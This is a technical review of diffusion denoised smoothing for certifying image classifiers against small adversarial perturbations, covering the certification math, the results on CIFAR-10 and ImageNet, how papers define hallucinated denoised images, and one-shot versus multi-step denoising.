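# Multi-step denoising, voting and fine-tuning in diffusion denoised smoothing

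## Certifying a classifier by denoising noisy copies of an image

Diffusion denoised smoothing (DDS) is a method for proving that small changes to an image cannot change the label a classifier gives it. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and cleans each copy with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise and is best known for generating pictures. An ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned copies, and the method returns the most common label. If nearly all the copies get the same label, a theorem converts that agreement into a distance, and no change to the image smaller than that distance can change the returned label.

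Certifying a larger distance takes more noise, and the results get much worse as the noise grows. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) introduced DDS in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* and tested it on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. They certified 71.1% of test images at distance 0.5, which was 14 percentage points more than any earlier method. At distance 3.0 they certified 13.1%, while the best earlier method in their comparison reached 23.4%. They suspect that a diffusion model working on a very noisy image tends to fill in content from another class. To improve the results, researchers have since proposed running the diffusion model for several steps, voting over several denoisings of the same noisy copy, adding a little noise back after denoising, and fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images.

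### Randomized smoothing

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, chosen so that a classifier mislabels the result. Many defences against such changes are heuristic, and stronger attacks have broken a good number of them. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every perturbation up to some size. Size here means Euclidean (L2) length, the square root of the summed squared changes over all pixel values, with each value running from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

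Randomized smoothing starts from a base classifier, which can be any procedure that turns one noisy image into one label. The smoothed classifier returns the label the base classifier is most likely to give when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ (the smoothing noise) is added to the image. The robustness guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may be as fragile as before.

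Cohen and colleagues proved how far the guarantee reaches. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of the winning label under noise, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Then the smoothed label stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.841 becomes 1, 0.977 becomes 2 and 0.99865 becomes 3. In practice nearly everyone sets p_B to 1 − p_A, as though all the remaining probability sat on a single rival, and the formula shrinks to

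R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

If an adversary shifts the image by δ, the distribution of noisy copies also shifts by δ. To bound how far the winning label's share can fall, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst base classifier that still gives the label with probability p_A around the original image. They show, by an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing, that this classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Under it, the label's share after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). They also prove that no larger radius can be certified from those probabilities alone, though a real network may well be stable further out.

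The simplified formula certifies nothing once p_A drops to one half, even if the runner-up class is far behind. As *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out, the two-class version can still certify a positive radius in that case, and the difference matters more at large σ, where the labels are spread over more classes. The DDS papers mostly use the simplified formula anyway.

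### The certification procedure

Nobody can compute the winning label's probability exactly for a neural network, so certification estimates it by sampling. The procedure from Cohen and colleagues is still the standard one:

1. Draw a few noisy copies of the image (they use 100), run each through the base classifier, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Draw N fresh noisy copies, the certification samples, and count how many receive the candidate label.
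3. Turn the count into p_A with a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard confidence bound for a proportion. The usual failure probability is 0.001, so the true probability lies below p_A at most once in a thousand runs.
4. If p_A exceeds one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh noisy copies because choosing a winner and measuring its lead on the same draws would overestimate that lead. If the first step picks the wrong candidate, the bound will almost always fall below one half and the procedure will abstain, which lowers accuracy but does not invalidate the guarantee.

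For example, if 9,900 of N = 10,000 copies get the candidate label, the raw share is 0.99, the bound is about 0.9865, and the radius is about 2.2σ. With σ = 0.5, the radius is about 1.1.

### The ceiling on the radius

The number of noisy copies, N, limits the certified radius for any image, even with a perfect base classifier. If all N copies get the same label, the best available lower bound on that label's probability is p_A = 0.001^(1/N), because a true probability that low would still produce N identical labels once in a thousand runs. For N = 10,000, p_A is 0.99931 and the radius is about 3.2σ, and for N = 100,000 the radius is about 3.8σ.

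| σ | Largest radius, N = 10,000 | Largest radius, N = 100,000 | p_A needed for radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99997 |
| 0.50 | 1.60 | 1.91 | 0.977 |
| 1.00 | 3.20 | 3.81 | 0.841 |

So σ = 0.25 certifies nothing at radius 1.0 under either budget. Drawing more samples is hardly practical, since radius 1.0 would take about 218,000 noisy copies that all receive the same label, and radius 1.5 would take about seven billion. In practice, a large radius requires a large σ, which is why the behaviour of denoisers at high noise matters so much.

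The radius is also sensitive to a few disagreeing copies when it is near its maximum. With σ = 0.5 and N = 10,000, about 180 copies can receive another label at a certified radius of 1.0, but only three can at 1.5. Even a denoiser that produces the wrong class on one copy in a thousand would usually lose the certificate at 1.5.

### Putting a denoiser in front of the classifier

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but one trained only on clean images performs poorly in this role. In a high-dimensional space, Gaussian noise is much larger than the perturbations being certified. On a 224 × 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194, while the certified radius is at most 1.6. Cohen and colleagues observe that the distributions of noisy and natural images hardly overlap, so ordinary training does not prepare a network for noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized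 Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) likewise reports that certified accuracy falls sharply without noise in training, so off-the-shelf models are hard to certify directly.

The original remedy was to train the classifier on noisy images. Some papers call the resulting noise-trained classifier a "smoothed model", but it is different from the smoothed classifier. Noise training works, but it requires retraining the classifier, usually once per noise level, and it lowers accuracy on clean images.

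In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) put a denoiser in front of an unmodified classifier. The two together serve as the base classifier, and the theorem applies to them unchanged. They trained a separate denoiser for each σ and compared two training objectives. One was plain reconstruction error. The other, which they call the stability objective, trains the denoiser so that the fixed classifier gives the denoised image the same label as the clean original. The stability objective worked better on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes). With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at radius 0.5, the classifier certified 4% of images on its own and 33% with a denoiser, compared with 52% for a classifier trained on noisy images.

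### Diffusion models as denoisers

DDS keeps this scheme but uses a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser. Carlini and colleagues credit Lee (2021) with the first attempt at this. It gained little, and they suspect that the diffusion models of the time were not good enough.

A diffusion model learns from images at many noise levels, indexed by a timestep t. At timestep t the noisy training image is

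x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε,

where x is the clean image, ε is standard Gaussian noise, and α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. (Later papers usually write ᾱ_t for this quantity and keep α_t for a single step.) Smoothing makes a slightly different object, x + σε, with the image at full strength. Multiplying it by √α_t lines up the image parts, and the noise parts then match when

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

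The right-hand side always increases with t, so each σ has one matching timestep. For some schedules, a formula gives this timestep directly. For others, a simple search finds it. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) increases t step by step until the ratio reaches σ², while *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) takes the nearest timestep on the model's grid.

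Certification papers put pixel values between 0 and 1, but these diffusion models take values between −1 and 1. The conversion, 2x − 1, doubles every distance, including the noise level σ. Zhang and colleagues therefore find the timestep by solving (2σ)² = (1 − α_t)/α_t. Carlini and colleagues describe the same correction as certifying on the wider scale and halving the radius. With either method, the usual noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 correspond to α_t of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. An implementation that omitted the doubling would denoise at a timestep meant for half the actual noise.

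Then comes the denoising itself, which DDS does with a single call to the model, known as one-shot denoising. The network outputs an estimate ε̂ of the noise, and simple algebra gives the estimate of the clean image:

x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t.

The classifier labels x̂, and that label is one of the N labels that are counted. Generating an image from scratch normally takes hundreds of calls to the denoiser, so using only one saves a lot of computation.

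Hedayatnia and colleagues substitute the definition of x_t into this formula and get x̂ = x + s(ε − ε̂), where s is the noise level on the model's own scale. The denoised image is the original plus s times the error in the noise estimate. The same relative error therefore moves the denoised image four times as far from the original at σ = 1.0 as at σ = 0.25, and the error also varies with σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between original and denoised image grew steadily with σ, both in raw pixels and on a measure of perceptual similarity.

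The diffusion model is trained to minimize squared error, so its best possible output is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how likely each is. This weighted collection of images is called the posterior. Zhang and colleagues prove that the one-shot output is close to the posterior mean whenever the model's training loss at that timestep is small. At low noise the possible clean images are nearly identical, so their average looks like the original, but at high noise they differ so much that the average is blurry.

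To test why a diffusion model can beat a denoiser trained specifically for this task, Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 over different ranges of noise and measured how often an off-the-shelf classifier labelled the denoised images correctly. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only on that noise level, 68.1% with one trained on three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the standard full range. Training on varied noise seems to help even when the test noise is fixed. The exception was at σ = 1.0, where the full-range model gave 44.8%, slightly less than the 46.0% from a model trained only on noise up to 1.0.

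### The usual protocol and how to read the tables

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the procedure labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Abstentions count as errors. At r = 0 this is the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images, which papers call clean accuracy.

Most papers report results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at σ of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, with N = 100,000 on CIFAR-10 and N = 10,000 on ImageNet. Computing time drives these choices. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image with 100,000 samples and a ResNet-50. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) put the total for all 50,000 validation images at over 1,500 GPU-hours on the same hardware. Adding a diffusion model takes far longer. Zhang and colleagues spent 553 seconds on denoising and 11 seconds on classification to certify one ImageNet image with 10,000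 samples. A fix that needs more calls to the classifier therefore adds much less time than one that needs more calls to the diffusion model. The long computing time also explains why Carlini and colleagues tested on 1,000 ImageNet images and Zhang and colleagues on 500.

Here are the DDS results of Carlini and colleagues on ImageNet, in percent:

| σ | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
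| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.50 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.00 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros come from the ceiling and would appear for any classifier, so they carry no information about the denoiser. The numbers just left of a zero reflect a strict test, since the 38.1% at radius 1.5 counts only images for which at most three of 10,000 noisy copies got a different label.

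Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 21 points and clean accuracy by nearly 23. Papers usually reduce such a table to one row by keeping the best σ for each radius, here 71.1, 54.3, 38.1, 29.5 and 13.1, with that σ's clean accuracy in small type beside each figure. No single classifier achieves that whole row, because someone who deploys the method has to pick one σ and gets only the accuracies for that σ. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) found that the σ giving the largest radius varies a lot from image to image, even when using DDS. They use a second smoothed model to predict σ for each input, which adds about 60% more computation.

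Some papers also report the average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over all test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. ACR favours high noise. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tables, one training recipe's ACR rises from 0.556 at σ = 0.25 to 0.784 at σ = 1.0, while its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 falls from 59.2% to 39.6%.

The choice of classifier is probably the biggest hazard in comparing papers. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, Carlini and colleagues report that DDS certifies 63.0% with a large vision transformer that had extra training data and 55.7% with a Wide-ResNet. Zhang's reimplementation with an older ResNet-110 certifies 45.8%. This 17-point spread, with no change to the method, is larger than many of the gains that papers claim for new methods. Small test sets add uncertainty. A certified accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points with 500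 images and about 1.6 with 1,000. Two methods tested on the same images share some of that error, so the gap between them is somewhat more reliable than either figure alone, but a lead of a point or two on ImageNet is weak evidence.

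## What counts as a hallucinated image

As the smoothing noise grows, DDS gets worse at labelling even unaltered images. Carlini and colleagues report these certified accuracies at radius 0, in percent. The first column gives each classifier's ordinary accuracy, with no noise and no denoiser:

| Test set and classifier | Clean images | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 97.9 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 49.5 |
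| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 95.2 | 83.8 | 65.8 | 33.2 |
| ImageNet, BEiT (a larger vision transformer) | 88.6 | 82.8 | 77.1 | 60.0 |

Accuracy falls further on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, even though CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. This is probably because a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image has about a fiftieth as many pixels as an ImageNet photograph, so a denoiser has much less to average over.

Papers on DDS often attribute drops in accuracy to hallucination, but they use the word for different faults that need different remedies. The classifier can mislabel a denoised image because the noise erased the information that distinguished the classes, because the denoiser filled in content from another class, or because the content is right but blurred and unlike the classifier's training images.

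### Three reasons for a wrong label

**Lost information.** Add enough noise to a photograph of a cat and the result could just as well have come from a photograph of a dog. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, work out how often an ideal denoiser would then return the original class. Take a clean image, add noise, draw a new clean image from the posterior, and check whether the class is the same. Let q_s be the probability of class s given the noisy image. The original class and the returned class are independent draws from the same distribution, so they agree with probability

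Σ_s q_s²,

and the average of this sum over noisy images is the success rate. If a noisy image is 90% likely to be a cat and 10% likely to be a dog, the ideal denoiser returns the original class 82% of the time. At 60% and 40%, it does so 52% of the time. Under complete noise the rate drops to 1/L for L equally common classes, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet.

Even an ideal denoiser makes some of these errors. But drawing an image at random is less accurate than always naming the more likely class, which would be right 90% and 60% of the time in the two examples. Liu and colleagues also prove a bound that links the success rate to how much information about the class is lost. If an ideal denoiser returns the original class only half the time on ten equally common classes, at least one of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the class is lost.

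A denoiser can also add content from the wrong class when the noisy image still points to the right one. In *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Jeong and Shin (2023) separate this from lost information by looking at how the labels of the noisy copies are spread. When information is lost, a well-calibrated procedure should give scattered labels, which they call over-smoothing. When nearly all the copies get the same wrong label, they call it over-confidence and suspect a bias in the denoiser, such as a diffusion model that has learned to associate a certain background with a certain class. The check takes little extra computation, since certification counts the labels anyway. However, it can't distinguish a biased denoiser from a bad classifier, because a classifier that consistently reads blur as the same wrong class would produce the same lopsided count.

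Diffusion models have class biases. Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, generated CIFAR-10 images from pure noise with two pretrained models. NVIDIA's EDM model made too many horses and cars and too few birds and deer, with a typical imbalance of 10–15% excluding the sampler's contribution. With the older DDPM model, 19% of the images were frogs instead of the correct 10%. A model with that bias would presumably also turn too many ambiguous noisy photographs into frogs, but Khilar measured the imbalance only on images generated from pure noise.

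The remaining possibility is **covariate shift**, where the denoised image still shows the right object but looks different from the clean images the classifier was trained on. One example is the blurry averages that one-shot denoising produces at high noise.

The two CIFAR-10 rows in the table help show the size of this effect. Both classifiers received images from the same diffusion model, so the lost information and the wrong-class content were the same for both. The vision transformer leads the Wide-ResNet by 2.7 points on clean images, and the lead grows to 4.3 points at σ = 0.25, 11.2 at 0.5 and 16.3 at 1.0. Carlini and colleagues conclude that the transformer copes better with the distribution shift that noising and denoising cause, and it is hard to see what else would widen the gap so much. The full effect of the shift may be larger than the gap, since the transformer probably suffers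 from it too.

Covariate shift and wrong-class content can each occur without the other, though they are sometimes treated as one thing. Hedayatnia and colleagues define covariate shift by the denoiser's misestimate of the noise, and say that Carlini's "hallucination after denoising" is the same phenomenon. But suppose an ideal denoiser drew its outputs from the posterior. Noising an image and drawing a clean one back would produce another sample from the original data distribution, so over a whole dataset the outputs would be distributed exactly like clean images. There would be no covariate shift, but some images of cats would still become images of dogs. Conversely, a denoised image of a cat can be blurrier than clean images and still show a cat, which is covariate shift without wrong-class content.

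For the same reason, the distances that Hedayatnia and colleagues measured between denoised images and their originals are not enough to establish a covariate shift. If denoising turns a cat into a sharp photograph of a dog, the result is far from the original, but the classifier has seen many dogs and will easily label it a dog.

### Two definitions, and three cases that strain them

Carlini and colleagues define hallucination as the diffusion model generating a signal from another class instead of reinforcing the correct one. They show example pictures but do not measure how often it happens. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, start from a similar idea, an image that has lost the meaning of its original class, but need a test that a computer can run on every training image. Their method, FT-CADIS,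 uses this test to choose images for fine-tuning. They add noise to a clean image with label y several times, denoise each copy, and classify it. A copy counts as non-hallucinated if the classifier labels it y, and as hallucinated otherwise.

The rule is convenient, and on sharp images with a good classifier its results will mostly match a human judge's. In harder cases, its results differ from those of the content definition.

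The FT-CADIS rule counts a blurred but faithful image of a cat as hallucinated if the classifier cannot recognize the cat, even though a person still can and the content is not hallucinated. Whether an image counts as hallucinated also depends on which classifier labels it. In one test at σ = 1.0, Carlini and colleagues found that the vision transformer correctly labelled 50.8% of single one-shot denoised images and the Wide-ResNet 35.8%. At least 15% of the images would therefore count as hallucinated for one classifier but not for the other.

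A noisy input may be ambiguous, say 60% likely to be a cat and 40% likely to be a dog. If the denoiser produces a realistic dog from it but the original was a cat, the image is hallucinated under both definitions. Yet even an ideal denoiser would make this mistake 40% of the time on such inputs. The rate of hallucinated images, however one counts them, is therefore a poor measure of a denoiser's quality unless one also knows how ambiguous the inputs were. Jeong and Shin would go further and call varied outputs desirable here, because they lead to varied labels, which let a smoothed classifier abstain instead of being confidently wrong.

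In the third case, an image stops counting as "hallucinated" during training. Jang and colleagues keep the denoiser fixed and fine-tune only the classifier. They reapply the rule at every training step, because the classifier at first fails on many denoised images that do show the right class. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, the share of training images whose denoised copies all pass the rule rises during fine-tuning. This rise comes from changes in the classifier, since the fixed denoiser is as likely to produce wrong-class content as before. In some cases the classifier will have learned to recognise a blurry cat, as intended. In others it may have learned to call a dog a cat because of a leftover detail such as the background, which the selection was supposed to prevent, and the rule does not distinguish between these cases.

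The term is therefore better defined by content. A hallucinated image is a denoised image that shows a different class from the original, whether or not any denoiser could have done better. A denoised image that shows the right class but that the classifier fails to recognise is a case of covariate shift. The FT-CADIS rule is best understood as a practical proxy that flags both kinds of image.

### Attempts to measure it since 2025

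Khilar's study comes closest to a direct measurement. Khilar pauses a diffusion model partway through generating an image, restarts it 12 times from that point with different random noise, and counts the classes that come out. The study did this for 320 images at 12 noise levels, a total of 46,080 restarts, and used a separate classifier with 98.4% test accuracy to label the results. Khilar treats an image's class as settled at a noise level if no more than one restart in 12 ends in a different class from the image itself, both at that level and at every lower level tested.

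For half the images, the choice between vehicle and animal was settled by the time the noise had fallen to 2.4, and the exact class by 1.1. Khilar's pixel values run from −1 to 1, so these figures correspond to smoothing noise of about 1.2 and 0.55. At σ = 0.5, the class of a typical CIFAR-10 image has therefore only just settled. At σ = 1.0, the choice between vehicle and animal is typically settled, but the model may still produce the wrong class. These thresholds are rough because the tested noise levels were about a factor of 1.5 apart.

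A stricter measure for a pair of classes is the noise level below which fewer than 5% of restarts cross from one class to the other. The median level, converted to smoothing noise, is about 1.1 for a vehicle and an animal, 0.8 for two vehicles and 0.44 for two animals.

Khilar also checked whether the restarts produce the classes in the right proportions. For a perfect model, the frequencies equal the posterior probabilities of the classes, which a classifier trained on noisy images can estimate. The frequencies and the estimates agreed well on average at every noise level. The distributions differed by slightly more than the classifier's error could explain, by up to about 0.06 in total variation (half the summed absolute differences between the class probabilities), at a level equivalent to σ of about 0.55. Khilar could not say whether the model or the classifier caused this. For a good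 diffusion model on CIFAR-10, most of the wrong-class images seem to be correct draws from ambiguous inputs. However, this evidence comes from a model run for 256 steps, and one-shot denoising as in DDS does not draw from the posterior.

The noise-aware classifier in the same study gives a rough idea of how much information is left in the noisy images. It is a small network with 85.2% accuracy on nearly clean images. Without a denoiser, it correctly labels 76.0%, 64.2% and 48.6% of noisy test images at the equivalents of σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Carlini's vision transformer gets 84.9%, 71.6% and 50.8% on single one-shot denoised images, so its lead shrinks from almost nine points to about two. At σ = 1.0, either both classifiers are close to the limit set by the noise, or denoising loses information that the small network can use. The limit can't be the whole explanation, since fine-tuning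 on denoised images brought accuracy at radius 0 to 54.4% in Jang and colleagues' tests on 1,000 images.

The evidence on ImageNet is less direct. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, added noise to clean images, denoised them without telling the model the class, and ran a classifier on the results. The error rate jumped once the noise passed a threshold, which was roughly halfway through the noise schedule for DiT-XL and close to the end for the stronger Stable Diffusion 3. They take the difference as a sign that a better model recovers the class from more noise, which would mean that the denoiser causes part of the error at a given noise level. However, the two models use different noise schedules, so their thresholds are not directly comparable. Both models also add noise to a compressed version of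 the image rather than to its pixels, so the thresholds cannot be converted into a smoothing σ.

*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) approaches the question through a network's internal features. The paper pretrains a network to give similar features to an image at neighbouring noise levels, fits a linear classifier to the features of clean images, and tests it on noisy ones. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 72.7% on clean images to 65.5%, 55.6% and 44.9% at the three usual noise levels. The paper describes the loss of similarity between noisy and clean images as a fundamental limitation of all diffusion-based methods. Some of the loss is surely unavoidable, but these figures do not show how much. DDS with BEiT still certifies 60.0% of ImageNet images at radius 0 with σ = 1.0, about 15 points more than the linear classifier's accuracy. DDS has the benefit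 of a vote over 10,000 copies, but a gap that large makes it unlikely that the linear classifier was using all the information available.

None of these studies measures how often the one-shot denoiser in DDS changes the content of an image. Work on hallucination in image generation does not fill this gap, because the word often has a different meaning there. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) defines a hallucinated sample as one that falls outside the range of the real data, so a convincing dog in place of a cat would not count. According to the paper, reliably detecting and quantifying even this kind of hallucination in natural images remains an open problem.

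### Why a few wrong labels matter

A certificate at a large radius needs near-unanimity, so even rare errors are expensive. With σ = 1.0 the radius is simply Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the share of noisy copies that may receive another label follows directly:

| Certified radius at σ = 1.0 | Share of other labels allowed | Copies allowed out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.9% | about 1,470 |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | about 180 |
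| 3.0 | 0.13% | 3 |

The counts in the last column are lower than the percentages suggest because certification uses a confidence bound and not the raw share.

Suppose the denoiser turns one in 100 noisy copies of a cat photograph into a dog, and everything else works perfectly. With 10,000 copies, the certified radius is at most about 2.2. Halving the rate of wrong-class images raises this limit only to about 2.4. The limits apply to each image separately, so the average error rate over a test set is a poor guide to results at large radii. If a denoiser failed completely on 1% of images and never on the rest, certified accuracy at radius 3 would barely fall. If it instead failed on 1% of the copies of every image, it would certify no images at that radius.

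Using more noise can still make sense, even though it causes more errors. If 1% of an image's copies are wrong at σ = 0.5, the radius formula gives 1.16. At σ = 1.0, the same image has a larger radius as long as fewer than about 12% of its copies are wrong. At small radii the extra errors outweigh this benefit, so the smallest σ is best at radius 0.5.

Carlini and colleagues blame hallucination for the shortfall of DDS at radius 3 on ImageNet. They give the shortfall as 7 percentage points, though the best earlier method in their table is about 10 points ahead.

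These results are consistent with DDS classifying most noisy copies of an image correctly and a few incorrectly. At radius 0, DDS has an accuracy of 60.0%, against 49.8% for the earlier method that reaches 23.4% at radius 3. But only 22% of the images that DDS gets right at radius 0 keep their certificate out to radius 3, compared with 47% for the other method, which trains an ensemble of classifiers on noisy images. Hallucination would produce occasional wrong labels, but so would a classifier that sometimes misclassifies blurry images. The paper's example pictures don't show which is the cause. At σ = 1.0, the invented details appear when the diffusion model runs through all its steps, while the one-shot images, which DDS uses, are blurry but mostly faithful.

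## One denoising step or several

One-shot denoising returns a blurry average of possible clean images. Running the diffusion model for many steps instead produces a sharp image close to one particular clean image, which may show the wrong class. Whether one step or many leads to more correct labels depends on the classifier and on whether the extra steps add fresh random noise.

### The posterior, its mean and its samples

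Let y = x + σε be a noisy copy of a clean image x. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of a candidate clean image x′ given y is proportional to

p(x′) · exp(−‖x′ − y‖² / 2σ²),

where p(x′) measures how common x′ is among clean images. Common images close to y get the most weight. A larger σ weakens the penalty for distance, so more candidates stay plausible. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, prove that an ideal diffusion model's random reverse process, started from y after the usual rescaling, generates images with exactly this density. An image with p(x′) = 0 never appears, so the ideal process only outputs the kind of image that classifiers train on. (The version in *DiffSmooth* has the rescaled image in the exponent, where the unscaled y belongs.)

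Each step of the process works as follows. Suppose the current image has noise level s and the network estimates the clean image as x̂. A random step down to a lower noise level u gives

(u²/s²) · current image + (1 − u²/s²) · x̂ + u√(1 − u²/s²) · fresh noise.

Halving the noise, for instance, keeps a quarter of the current image, takes three quarters from the estimate and adds new noise almost as strong as the target level. A deterministic step leaves out the fresh noise and uses different weights:

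(u/s) · current image + (1 − u/s) · x̂.

With many small steps, the deterministic version follows a smooth path, given by the probability flow ODE, from the noisy image to a clean one. The ODE turns the distribution of noisy images into the distribution of clean ones, but each noisy image leads to only one clean image.

If u = 0, both formulas reduce to x̂, so one-shot denoising is the one-step version of either sampler. For a well-trained network, x̂ is close to the posterior mean. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between them, but it is loose at high noise because it depends on the training loss, which includes uncertainty that no network can remove. Even a network that output exactly the posterior mean would have a large loss there.

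Zhang and colleagues also prove that a random multi-step output stays within a certain distance of the original image with high probability, and they infer that it will usually keep the original's label. The bound is too loose to support this inference. It adds the length of the noise to another term that is at least about as large. At σ = 0.5 the total is roughly the distance between an all-black and an all-white image, which is the largest distance possible between two images.

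### A one-dimensional example

*Consistency Purification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares the samplers on a line with only two equally common clean points, −1 and +1. Suppose −1 belongs to class A and +1 to class B, the noise has σ = 1, and the noisy observation is 0.3.

The distance from 0.3 to +1 is 0.7, which gives a weight of exp(−0.245) = 0.78. The distance to −1 is 1.3, which gives 0.43. After normalizing, the posterior is 65% for +1 and 35% for −1.

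- One-shot denoising returns the mean, 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.29 after rounding. No clean point has this value. The general formula is tanh(y/σ²). (The paper prints it as a fraction with a minus sign in the denominator that should be a plus.)
- Random multi-step denoising returns +1 about 65% of the time and −1 about 35% of the time.
- Deterministic denoising returns +1 every time.

Even a coarse deterministic sampler reaches +1 in three steps, with the noise level going from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 to 0. The network's successive estimates are 0.29, 0.83 and 1.00. Li and colleagues explain why the path can't end at −1. The pulls of the two points cancel at zero, so a path that starts there stays there, and two paths of the same equation never cross. Every positive observation therefore ends at +1 and every negative one at −1.

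If the original point was +1 and the classifier labels everything above zero as class B, we can work out how often each method gives the right label over many noisy copies. The information column gives how much the output reveals about the class, out of the one bit needed to determine it. The radius column ignores sampling error.

| Denoiser | Information about the class | Copies labelled correctly | Certified radius |
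|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean (one-shot) | 0.49 bits | 84.1% | 1.00 |
| Random sample | 0.23 bits | 77.5% | 0.76 |
| Deterministic sample | 0.37 bits | 84.1% | 1.00 |

The posterior mean is almost never a real data point, but it does as well as the deterministic sample here because the classifier's boundary happens to lie exactly halfway between the classes. A classifier trained only on −1 and +1 need not have its boundary there. If the boundary were at 0.5, the classifier would still be perfect on clean data, but on posterior means it would label only 67% of the noisy copies of +1 correctly, and the radius would drop to 0.45. Accuracy on class A would rise, but average accuracy over the two classes would fall to about 81%. The deterministic sampler would be unaffected, since it only outputs −1 and +1.

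Li and colleagues point out that the deterministic sampler returns the clean point nearest to the observation in this example, but this depends on the two points being equally common. If 90% of the data were at +1, the sampler would have to send exactly 10% of noisy observations to −1, which puts its cut-off at about −0.72. It would then turn an observation of −0.9 into −1, even though there is a 60% chance that the original was +1. A deterministic sampler therefore doesn't always pick the most likely class. Li and colleagues concede more generally that the equation guarantees only that outputs follow the data distribution, and that a purified image may have a different meaning from the original.

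### The information-loss argument

When Carlini and colleagues introduced DDS, they chose one-shot denoising for accuracy as well as speed. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. On its first call, the network sees the whole noisy image, and so has all the available information about the original.
2. Each later step mixes the estimate with the current image and adds fresh Gaussian noise.
3. These operations can only destroy information about the original, because nothing new about it ever enters.
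4. Labelling the image should therefore be easier after one step than after many.

They add that a sampler with many steps does part of the classification, because how it fills in the image helps determine the class.

In the paper's ImageNet examples at σ = 1.0, multi-step denoising sometimes produces an image of something other than the original, and the BEiT classifier labels it accordingly. The classifier recognizes more of the one-shot images, even though they are blurry. An appendix repeats the comparison with several random seeds.

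Points 1 to 3 are correct for a random sampler. Point 4 doesn't quite follow, because information theory limits the best possible classifier, while DDS uses a fixed one trained on clean images. That classifier may be unable to use some of the information in a blurry image, and it may do better with a sharp image that contains less. The table for the one-dimensional example also shows that losing information doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The deterministic sampler discards about a quarter of the information about the class but labels just as many copies correctly, because it discards the strength of the evidence, which a hard label doesn't keep anyway. The random sampler does worse because it sometimes returns the less likely class.

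The argument is also weak for deterministic samplers, because they add no fresh noise. For a smooth data distribution, an exact deterministic path is reversible, so in principle one could recover the noisy image from the clean one.

Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, give a numerical comparison of one-shot denoising with a single random multi-step draw. They used the same kind of ImageNet diffusion model and BEiT classifier as Carlini and colleagues, with a schedule of 20 evenly spaced timesteps in place of the original 1,000. They report certified accuracy at radius 0 and, separately, a more lenient clean accuracy that apparently does not count abstentions as errors. All figures are percentages:

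| σ | Certified at r = 0, one-shot | Certified at r = 0, random draw | Clean accuracy, one-shot | Clean accuracy, random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 62.0 | 57.6 | 69.6 | 68.4 |
| 1.5 | 38.4 | 40.0 | 55.2 | 58.0 |
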